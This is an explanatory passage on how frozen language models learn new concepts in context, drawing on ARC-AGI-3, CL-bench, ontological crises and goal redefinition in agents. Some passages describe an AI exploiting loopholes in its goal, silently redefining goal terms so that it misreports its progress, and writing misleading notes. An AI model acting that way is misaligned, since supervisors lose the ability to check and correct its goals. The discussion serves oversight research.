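The last column needs explaining. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model receives on each turn. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other setup uses what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, a harness for one company's models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the first perfect score by any model, achieved with this adapter. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, GPT-6 Astra was already reasoning at its maximum effort in the standard run, so too little reasoning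 probably doesn't explain the gap. Memory is a more likely reason, because in the standard setup the model depends on its own notes, and a detail it didn't write down may be gone when it matters several levels later.

The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the 99.9% to the harness. The foundation originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because designers can build their own strategies into them. In the foundation's early tests, a harness from Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python code over the record of its past moves. Opus went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another, so the harness mainly suited the kind of game its designers had seen.

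GPT-6 Astra's adapter worked across nearly all the games, so tricks for particular games are unlikely to explain the result. The model's weights were the same in both runs, and a harness that gives no hints about the rules only changes how the context is arranged. If the model learned a game's rules from the record of its own play, it learned them in context, whichever program kept the record.

A better reason for doubt is that developers may have trained their models on similar games, since they can generate millions of grid games and check the results automatically. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one of them, Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering, in which green is 3, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Specialised systems have also improved quickly. Tufa Labs won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58%, using a small network that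 learned which actions change the screen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team won this year's competition with 72.56%. That is close to the best general models' scores on the standard setup, although the competition uses a different set of private games.

This kind of training would teach a model how to explore a grid game, much as reinforcement learning taught small models to use a dictionary, but the model would still have to discover the rules of a private game from its context.

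### Old notions in new combinations

To keep the required knowledge small, the designers built the games only from notions that psychologists find in young children, such as lasting objects that collide, symmetry and rotation, inside and outside, gravity and bouncing, and things that pursue goals. Each game is new in how it combines these notions. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. As one check, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions.

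Every rule in ls20, for example, is therefore a definable concept, one that a player can spell out in concepts it already has. "The square opens when the corner symbol has the same orientation as the one inside it" uses only the concepts of sameness, orientation and entering. Most people would call the symbol a key and the square a lock. Success on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a frozen model can build such concepts quickly from its own observations. Doing so is much harder than reading a definition, but success isn't evidence that a model can acquire a primitive concept.

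The models' notes fit this description. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's example from a game called s5i5, where Astra recorded the level, the orientation of something it called a "hub" and the lengths of several mechanisms, and listed which controls performed which operations. Astra had given an ordinary word a precise role in the game, so that one short label replaced a long description. Rule and Piantadosi's example of packing symbols into named chunks works the same way. ARC Prize also says that Astra outperformed people on 96% of levels. That must refer to the adapted setup, since a model that outperformed people on that many levels could not have scored only 62.7%.

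Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by these notes but asked how robust the ability is. Someone who understands a lock in one level can recognise it in another, explain it, or spot a broken one. Winning the game requires only some of these abilities.

### Do the solvers have a rule they can reuse?

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on the original ARC puzzles, which normally ask only for the output grid that matches a new input grid. In one puzzle, each row of a 3-by-3 grid contains one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. A person who has seen the rule can do much more with it than fill in one grid, so the researchers added five tests for each puzzle:

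| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program that carries out the rule |
| Classification | Say which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows it |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule, staying close to the original |
| Inversion | Find an input that would produce a given output |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tests on only 37.6%. For the five models in the study, the drop was between 25 and 52 percentage points. Part of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 87.6% chance on each test would pass all five only 52% of the time. But on fifty new puzzles, which the models could not have seen in training, they passed all five tests on only 1% to 8%. The researchers had checked only that a colleague could solve the ordinary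 version of each new puzzle, so it is unclear how many people would pass all five tests.

Some wrong answers seemed to contradict the model's own rule. Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model wrote a program that solved the original puzzle but then got another test wrong. On the old puzzles, the program agreed with the model's wrong answer only 21% of the time. Most of the wrong answers therefore broke a suitable rule that the model had written, rather than consistently following a mistaken one. Models did the same in Decay World when they stated the 1% rule but calculated with energy.

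The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each test ran in a new context. The model answering the classification question couldn't see the program it had written and had to work out the rule again from the examples, whereas a person would have remembered the rule. Chance also played a large part. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 old puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs. These results show that the models did not reliably find the rule on every attempt. Putting all five tests in one conversation would show whether a model that has found the rule can keep using it.

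*ConceptARC at Scale* comes closer to measuring how consistently a model applies a rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles around 16 spatial and semantic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". Each puzzle had three examples and ten test inputs, and only a perfect grid counted. The best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, got 63.5% of the test inputs right:

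| | At least one of ten right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93% | 23% |
| If it either had the rule or didn't | 63% | 63% |
| If every answer were an independent chance | 100% | 1% |

The bottom two rows show what the same average would be in two extreme cases, and the real model falls between them. It was often partly right about a puzzle, which could mean that it had a rough version of the rule, or that it had the rule but made mistakes when writing out large grids. Its scores were highest on positions (83% on "center") and low on comparing and counting (36% on "same and different" and 33% on "count").

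The researchers also compared the models' hidden representations at the end of the examples. Puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar representations even when the rest of the rule was different. At the best layer, a puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for how the grids looked reduced this only to 72%. The models seem to represent a new rule partly by the familiar operation it uses, as we would expect of a learner that composes old concepts. But Mondorf and colleagues didn't test whether the models rely on these representations when they answer.

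These were weaker models than the ones that later mastered the games. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The newer models must be reusing a game's rules from one level to the next, since they couldn't match a person's number of moves if they had to rediscover the rules on each level. We don't know whether they could also explain the rules or spot a recording that broke them.

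### A benchmark of rule books

CL-bench comes from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in February, with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. A context might hold the law of a fictional country, the syntax of an invented programming language, a product manual or a table of measurements. Domain experts wrote the contexts by making material up, altering real material, or using material so specialised or recent that models had probably seen little of it. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours on average to prepare. The model's input averages about 10,000 tokens and can reach 65,000.

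The experts also wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements for each task, 31,607 in all. These cover facts, calculations, completeness and format. A language model, GPT-5.1, checks each answer and counts it as correct only if it meets every requirement. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average and as many as 114.

This makes the scores look very low. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them on an average task is

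0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, so a model that solves a quarter of the tasks probably meets somewhat fewer than 92% of the requirements. But it could still meet most of them.

In the first evaluation, ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. Results varied widely by kind of material. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal or technical regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks that involved an unfamiliar mathematical system. On average, the models solved 11.8% of the tasks that required finding a pattern in data or simulating an environment.

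The researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks to check that the tasks depend on them, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 0.9%. That rules out answering from memory. It is weaker evidence that the ideas in the contexts are new, because many of the questions make no sense without their contexts.

### A right answer that failed

In one task, the context is a table of an electron's positions as it spirals through a magnetic field, and the question is at what angle it entered. The instructions ask for a brief justification, no chat and a particular format. A spiral consists of steady motion along the field and circular motion across it, so the angle depends on the two speeds at the start. The first time step is 1.430 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds:

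| Direction | Distance in the first step (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 6.49 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.54 × 10⁶ |
| y | 8.17 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.71 × 10⁴ |
| z | 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.91 × 10⁶ |

The position along z grows steadily, so the field points that way. The speed across the field combines x and y and comes to 4.54 × 10⁶ metres per second, because y adds almost nothing. Then

tan θ = 4.54 / 8.91 = 0.51, so θ = 27.0°

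GPT-5.2 did all of this and gave the right answer, 27.0 degrees, but failed the task because it missed two of the thirteen requirements. It did not explain why it assumed that the field points along z, and it did not state the units of the table's columns.

Neither involves learning something new, though a scientist might reasonably want both. The physics is in textbooks, and the context supplied only numbers and instructions about presentation. Another task, about a regulation on elevators in Ontario, required the model to begin with "great question", use bullet points and stay under 150 words. GPT-5.1 correctly identified the organisation the question was about but failed other requirements.

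Other tasks are closer to learning a rule book. In one, the context is a fictional drone company's software manual, and the user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusty wind. The user tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command. But its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual requires and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination, so it met only two of the four requirements. The concepts were easy, but the model failed to use all of the relevant material.

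Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something and 35% broke a formatting rule. Many failed in more than one of these ways. Models did worse with longer contexts. Most solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000.

The requirements are strict but mostly fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or its context. Twelve methods for helping a model use the material, such as better retrieval or having it check its own answer, gave only limited gains. Scores have not obviously risen since February. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* listed MiniMax M3 at 20.5% in June 2026. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports a best score of 22.2%, by GPT-5.5, on CL-bench Life, a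 sister benchmark built from everyday material such as activity logs. All of these models are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so a large jump like the one on the games may already have happened.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The age of the models explains much of the gap between 79% and 24%. Models from around the same time did better on CL-bench than on the games. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1% of the CL-bench tasks, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the games.

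The scores also measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, so the model in the made-up example got 34% without finishing the game, while an answer that meets fifteen of sixteen requirements scores zero on CL-bench. ARC-AGI-3 scores are relative to human performance, but CL-bench has no human baseline, and a careful expert who saw only the instructions might also miss many of the requirements. People who checked 100 of GPT-5.1's verdicts on CL-bench answers found more than 90% correct, but an error rate of even a few percent matters when the best score is 24%.

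Games also give the player feedback. If a model playing ls20 wrongly guesses that the mark on the floor opens the door, its next few moves will reveal the mistake. In CL-bench the model answers once and isn't told that it forgot the airspace request. This difference also affects training. The foundation argues that reasoning models improve fastest where they have enough background knowledge and an exact check on their answers. Games provide that check with almost no effort, while experts spent thousands of hours writing CL-bench's requirements.

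Finally, a rule book can conflict with what a model already knows. ARC-AGI-3's designers avoided resemblance to existing games, so a model has few old habits to fall back on. Some CL-bench contexts alter real events, definitions or technical documents, and a model may revert to the original version, as some did with the altered laws of physics. Dou and colleagues designed the benchmark partly with this in mind, but they report scores by subject and type of task, not by whether the material was altered or invented. A direct test would pair each altered document with an equally complicated one that resembles nothing real, and compare a model's errors on the two.

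## Changing the concepts in which a goal is stated

A goal keeps its meaning throughout a grid game or a question about a rule book, but some AI agents work for long enough that the meaning of their goal can change. An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, passing it new observations each time and carrying out the actions it chooses. A frozen model remembers nothing between calls, so the program also gives it the written goal and notes from its earlier work. As the notes grow, they may come to describe the world in terms that the goal doesn't use.

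Suppose an agent manages a conservation fund, and its goal is "Keep the African elephant from dying out." Until 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which publishes the Red List of threatened species, assessed the African elephant as a single species. It now assesses the savanna elephant and the forest elephant separately. Suppose also that the agent's model was trained only on text from before this change, and that the agent comes across the genetic evidence for two species during its work.

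The goal doesn't specify whether saving only the savanna elephant would be enough. "African elephant" gets its meaning partly from the weights, which reflect how people used the phrase in the training text, and partly from the rest of the context. A note can change what the agent does, but the old usage in the weights still applies to anything the notes don't cover. In most language models, a token's hidden representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a note placed after the goal can't change how the model represents "elephant" in the goal. The model has to combine the goal and the note later, when it chooses an action.

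### Keeping a new concept in the notes

If the program leaves a note out of the context, the model loses what it learned from that note. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured this with invented facts, such as that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C. Under lenient marking, a small Qwen3 model answered 91% of questions correctly with the relevant fact in its prompt and 4% without it. Training the facts into the weights one after another worked less well. After twenty facts, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones correctly under strict marking if the training had repeated each fact in the same words, and 46% if it had used varied examples.

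Notes can also lose their meaning gradually. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* describes this happening when software repeatedly summarises an agent's memory. For example, a note might begin as "forest and savanna elephants are separate species, and the fund must save both". One summary shortens it to "protect forest and savanna elephants", and the next to "protect elephants". Both summaries look reasonable, but the goal has its old meaning again.

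Even an intact note may not be enough, because an agent can have updated information in its context and still act on an older version. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this "state drift". Better retrieval can't fix it, because the information has already reached the model. Models had a similar problem with the hidden grids, where they represented a layout but mostly failed to use it.

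Agents seem good at remembering their task. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) examined coding agents that built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, while software condensed their context several times. A language model reviewed samples of their work and judged that 96% to 100% of the operations still served the goal. But nothing the agents learned changed what the words of the goal meant, so these results don't show how an agent would handle the elephants.

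### De Blanc's corridor

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent with a model of the world made up of possible states, and a utility function that assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the utility function has no values for the new states, and the agent can't plan until the new states have values. De Blanc named this general problem an ontological crisis.

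Programmers might give an agent that knows only classical physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms as basic objects. De Blanc considered avoiding the problem by defining goals in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same under any theory. But people usually care about the world itself, and an agent could manipulate its readings.

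De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into the old states and then use the old values. A map φ gives, for each new state s, the probability that it corresponds to each old state o. The new utility is the average:

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

To test this, de Blanc imagined an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

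The procedure also needs a map back from the old cells to the new ones. It looks for the pair of maps that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions. Suppose the agent is in the second of the five new cells and steps right into the third. The old model can predict this step by translation. The map φ takes the new second cell to the old second cell, and a step right leads to the old third cell. The map back then gives probability 0.283 to the correct cell, the new third, and 0.715 to the new fourth.

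The procedure penalises a wrong prediction using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the true outcome is certain, this is just −ln p, where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the truth. These are the penalties for a step right with de Blanc's best maps:

| Starting cell | True cell after the step | Probability given to the true cell | Penalty |
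|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.715 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.283 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.360 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.000 | 0 |

The program adds the penalties for steps to the left, for predictions in the opposite direction and for differences in what the agent would see, then gradually adjusts the maps to reduce the total. In the best result, the two cells at the left end of the new corridor matched the two at the left end of the old one, and likewise on the right. The middle cell matched the old second cell with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The translated goal still gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

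### Where the procedure is arbitrary

The corridor goal is easy to translate because it concerns only the end cell. Other goals depend on the middle cell. These are the results with de Blanc's maps, rounded:

| Goal | Utilities of the four old cells | Utilities of the five new cells |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Get as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |
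| Stay in the left half | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |

In the second goal, each step right was originally worth 1. After translation the steps are worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, although nothing about the corridor makes the outer steps more valuable. With equal steps, the five cells would have utilities 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose it can either stay in the fourth cell or take a gamble that puts it in the third or fifth cell with equal probability. The gamble is worth 2.25 on average with either set of utilities. Staying is worth 2 with the procedure's utilities, so the agent gambles, but it would be indifferent with equal steps because staying would also be worth 2.25.

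De Blanc's program started its search from random maps, found several different solutions that small changes couldn't improve, and kept the best of ten runs, so two agents with the same evidence could end up with different goals. The total also gives every state equal weight, however rarely the agent visits it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models of the world.

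A deeper problem is that the procedure uses only how the states behave and ignores what they are called. Suppose the elephant agent's old model has two states, one with African elephants and one without, and its sensors report only whether any elephants are left. The new model distinguishes a world with both species from a world with only savanna elephants. Both match the old state with elephants, so the procedure would probably give both a utility of 1. Because it preserves the old goal accurately, it can't show that losing the forest elephant might matter.

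### When a concept has several successors

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the breakdown of the concepts in a goal "model splintering". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the old concepts to the new picture of the world. The term covers cases ranging from a classifier deciding whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to an agent discovering that its basic theory of the world is wrong.

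Some concepts have one clear successor. Energy means something slightly different after Einstein, but physicists agree on which quantity in the new theory continues the old one. The everyday concept of temperature has two successors, the physical quantity that a thermometer measures and how hot or cold something feels. A metal bench and a wooden bench can have the same temperature on a cold morning, but the metal one feels colder. An agent with the goal of keeping the benches equally warm would need to know which successor its owners meant.

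Armstrong and colleagues turned one such case into an image test. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It is then shown pictures where the face and the word disagree. Its training fits both "reward smiles" and "reward the word 'happy'", so it should produce both as candidates rather than silently pick one. There are many more than two possible candidates, since any curve in a face or a letter could have been what mattered. Armstrong suggests using unlabelled examples from the new situation to find which features no longer occur together, and building candidates only from those.

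Armstrong also tried to describe splintering mathematically, but found the framework so general that it was easy to construct examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. Armstrong knows of no theory showing that extrapolation must work or that it can't, and thinks the question is mostly experimental.

In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), Armstrong applies the idea to the instruction "prevent human suffering". Most people can apply it in ordinary situations and have some idea of how to extend it to new ones. Nobody can define it precisely enough to cover cases such as imperfect copies of human minds or a system that describes the world as quantum fields. Armstrong concludes that an AI will need the human ability to extend such instructions sensibly, and that mathematically precise definitions don't remove this need, because someone still has to judge whether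 they fit the new situation.

### Three ways to respond to the elephant evidence

Suppose the fund can pay for ten teams of rangers, and the agent has estimated the chance that each species survives the century under two plans. If the two species' fates are independent, the chances are:

| Plan | Savanna elephant survives | Forest elephant survives | At least one survives | Both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
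| Ten teams for the savanna | 99.9% | 50% | 99.95% | 49.95% |
| Five teams for each | 98% | 90% | 99.8% | 88.2% |

If the goal means that some African elephants must survive, the agent should send all ten teams to the savanna. If it means that both species must survive, the agent should divide the teams.

One response is to record a new fact and leave the term unchanged. The agent writes in its notes that forest and savanna elephants are genetically distinct, but "African elephant" in the goal still covers both together. This succeeds if the agent uses the fact in its plans and still judges those plans by the old goal. For example, it should stop counting on savanna elephants to replace lost forest elephants, but it should still send all ten teams to the savanna. If it starts dividing the teams between savanna and forest, it has redefined the term without saying so. That is a failure even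 if dividing them is the better plan, because nobody reading the notes could see that the goal had changed.

The agent or its supervisors could instead redefine the term in the notes: "In the goal, 'African elephant' means each of the two species." To succeed, the agent must divide the teams in every later session. It must also apply the new meaning where the note gives no instructions. For example, if someone asks whether the goal would be met with only savanna elephants left, it should say no. It should keep the new meaning after reading a ranger's report that uses the old one, and it shouldn't change what "dying out" means. It should also behave much the same if the note is reworded without changing its content.

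Finally, they could restate the goal in new terms. If biologists came to think that "species" is the wrong unit, for example, the new goal might be to preserve every African elephant population that has long been genetically separate. This is the hardest response to judge, because the new goal should sometimes disagree with the old one. A reasonable standard is that the two agree wherever the old goal was clear (losing all the elephants is still the worst outcome), that each disagreement follows from something the agent has learned, and that the people who set the goal accept the disagreements when they see them. De Blanc's procedure restates a goal and does well on agreement with the old one, but it includes no step for asking people whether they accept the disagreements.

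The agent doesn't always have to choose a response before it acts. Dividing the teams lowers the chance of success by only 0.15 percentage points under the old meaning and raises it by 38 points under the new one. An agent that kept both meanings in consideration, as Armstrong recommends for the smiling faces, could divide the teams now and ask its supervisors about the goal later. This works only when some plan is good under every candidate meaning.

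### Does a written redefinition hold?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have redefined a term in an agent's own goal and then measured whether its actions followed the new meaning. The closest studies redefine words in short tasks, so any conclusion about goals drawn from them is an inference.

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairs made from 30 common words. For example, the prompt might say to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then ask the model to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the substituted word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

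The researchers then added one sentence between the redefinition and the question, without saying that it was relevant. An ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more likely completion again. A sentence that used "letter" in its usual postal sense weakened the effect of the redefinition but didn't reverse it. Agents often read sentences that use words in their old senses, so a redefined goal term could easily revert to its old meaning in the same way. However, the study used one fairly old model, which had to answer without reasoning first. It also measured which word the model would write, and a model can understand a redefinition without adopting the new word itself.

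Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested a more demanding change. They asked models to sort political texts into categories using written definitions, but they had shuffled the definitions among the category names. The definition of a march might stand next to the word "rally", for example, so the right answer for a text about a march would be "rally". These are the results for Mistral-7B, a small model, with the score from guessing evenly added for comparison:

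| Texts | Categories | Followed the new definition | Kept the name's old meaning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 2.0% |

The model followed the new definitions at about the rate expected from guessing. Further training on the original categories made both it and a small Llama model keep the old meanings more often. Adding examples whose labels matched the new definitions did help. If this holds for agents, a note that redefines a term should include some example decisions made under the new meaning, such as a past budget reworked to fit it.

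Newer models respond more to definitions, at least when the change is smaller. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) compares how Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 label the same texts under rival definitions that researchers use for six concepts. Scholars disagree, for instance, about whether a labour strike counts as a protest. To measure the effect of wording alone, the researchers also paraphrased some definitions without changing their rules. Changing the definition altered 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrasing it did.

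This study is the best evidence that a written definition can change how a frozen model applies a familiar term. It is also closer to the elephant case, where the note moves a concept's boundary rather than replacing the concept. But the study measured how many labels changed, not whether the changes were correct. In Decay World, models made errors by stating a new law and then calculating with standard physics, which is a reason to check an agent's decisions as well as its explanation of the term.

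### Adding one word to a frozen model

Notes can describe a new concept only in words the model already has. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., 2025) describes adding a new word to the model instead. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding, which the first layer receives as input. The researchers added one token to the four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and trained only its embedding, leaving every other weight frozen.

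The training data consisted of 700 questions, each with "Give me a ___ answer" added and the new word in the gap. Each question came with an answer that showed the intended concept, such as flattery, and an ordinary answer that didn't. Training adjusted the new word's embedding to make answers of the intended kind more likely. The training data did not include a definition of the word.

The researchers measured the new word's effect as the share of the gap it closed between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the "single sentence" concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which brought the average down to about two sentences.

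The researchers also asked Gemma what each new word meant, using a twelve-part questionnaire, and had a stronger model condense its replies into an instruction. They then put this instruction in the prompt in place of the new word, to see whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. They did the same with single words that Gemma offered as synonyms. The figures are percentages of the gap closed:

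| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answer | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answer | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The descriptions were often accurate. Gemma's description of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", which is surprising because its training contained only examples of the behaviour. The description of the "like" concept failed, perhaps because a person who saw many answers full of "like" would also have trouble guessing that this was the point.

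The synonyms are less reliable, and many seem to reflect the embedding's starting point rather than what it learned in training. Each new embedding started as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word. For "like" that word was "single", and Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For short answers it was "accurate", and the synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical".

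Some synonyms worked for reasons a person wouldn't guess. In an informal early test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 to 4. An agent that restated its goal in words like this could behave consistently while its notes misled people who read them.

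This is training, not in-context learning, although it changes only a few thousand numbers. It is also a weak test of whether a model can learn a new concept, because Gemma already had the concepts of flattery and brevity, and the new word mainly gave it a quick way to select them. A harder test used a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to its usual ones, a concept everyday English has no word for. After training, 67% of Gemma's answers met the standard when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples. An embedding can therefore convey some distinctions to a frozen model better than a few examples can, though the gap may be smaller for strong models. In a separate test of the simpler concepts, Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well from ten examples in its context, while Gemma did badly.

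Plug-in evaluation would also be useful for goals. Supervisors could ask the elephant agent what "African elephant" means in its goal, replace the phrase with the agent's explanation, and see whether the agent still divides the teams the same way. If its decisions change, the explanation omits or adds something. Nobody seems to have tried this with an agent.

### Should the concepts in a goal stay fixed?

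The main argument for keeping a goal's concepts fixed is that this protects against drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that pressure from the context can pull many agents away from their goals, although most of the models did extremely well on short tests. An agent that is allowed to redefine its terms can also drift in a way that is harder to notice, because it can truthfully report that it is meeting its goal as it now understands it. Armstrong warns that a system trying hard to achieve a goal will look for odd cases where it can score well without doing what people wanted. The elephant agent could decide that frozen embryos count as surviving elephants and spend its whole budget on storing them.

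In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider whether an institution could use advanced AI to keep its goals stable for a very long time. Citing de Blanc, they regard shifts in the meaning of concepts as an especially difficult source of drift, but they think an institution could control it. It could store its goal as a mind able to interpret that goal, and restart the mind from the same state for each difficult decision, so that unrelated experience cannot change its judgement. For important decisions, the institution could start many copies of the mind, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Frozen language models suit this plan well, because every new conversation starts from the same weights.

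Fixing the words of a goal doesn't settle how to apply them, and even a very precise definition can be the wrong one. Armstrong gives the example of an AI designed to be indifferent to whether people switch it off in one particular way. It won't resist being switched off that way, but it might melt down the off switch to make a commemorative coin. The elephant agent's old concept has the same kind of fault, because it lets the agent abandon the forest elephant while following its goal exactly.

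Moral concepts can be wrong too. Armstrong's favourite example is the statement in the American Declaration of Independence that "all men are created equal". Its authors did not intend women to vote, but people later used the same principle to argue that they should. An agent whose goal kept the 1776 meaning of "men" would have been very stable and would have blocked that change. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this danger, noting that an institution could keep even an incoherent set of values stable by preventing philosophical progress.

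Much therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a correction from drift. *AGI and Lock-in* lists three signs of drift. The new judgement may contradict something the original goal stated clearly. A less informed copy of the system, given a fair summary of the new judgement, may be sure that the judgement breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the judgement may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the system heard the arguments.

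The elephant redefinition would probably pass all three tests, since a fresh copy of the model that read the genetic evidence might well agree that the goal should cover both species. Votes for women might fail the test that asks a less informed copy, because many of the men who signed the Declaration would have rejected them even after hearing a fair summary of the argument. That test would have counted one of the clearest cases of moral progress as drift. Checking whether the order of the arguments matters avoids this problem, because it doesn't require approval from someone who still holds the old concepts. But if every copy has the same bias from training, they could all reach the same wrong conclusion in any order.

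Leaving the decision to people helps, but Armstrong points out that an AI could influence them, and that people don't yet have standards for what counts as unfair pressure in situations they have never faced. If a frozen agent's redefinition exists only in its notes, supervisors can at least read it before approving it, and they can restore the old meaning later by deleting it and any notes that depend on it.
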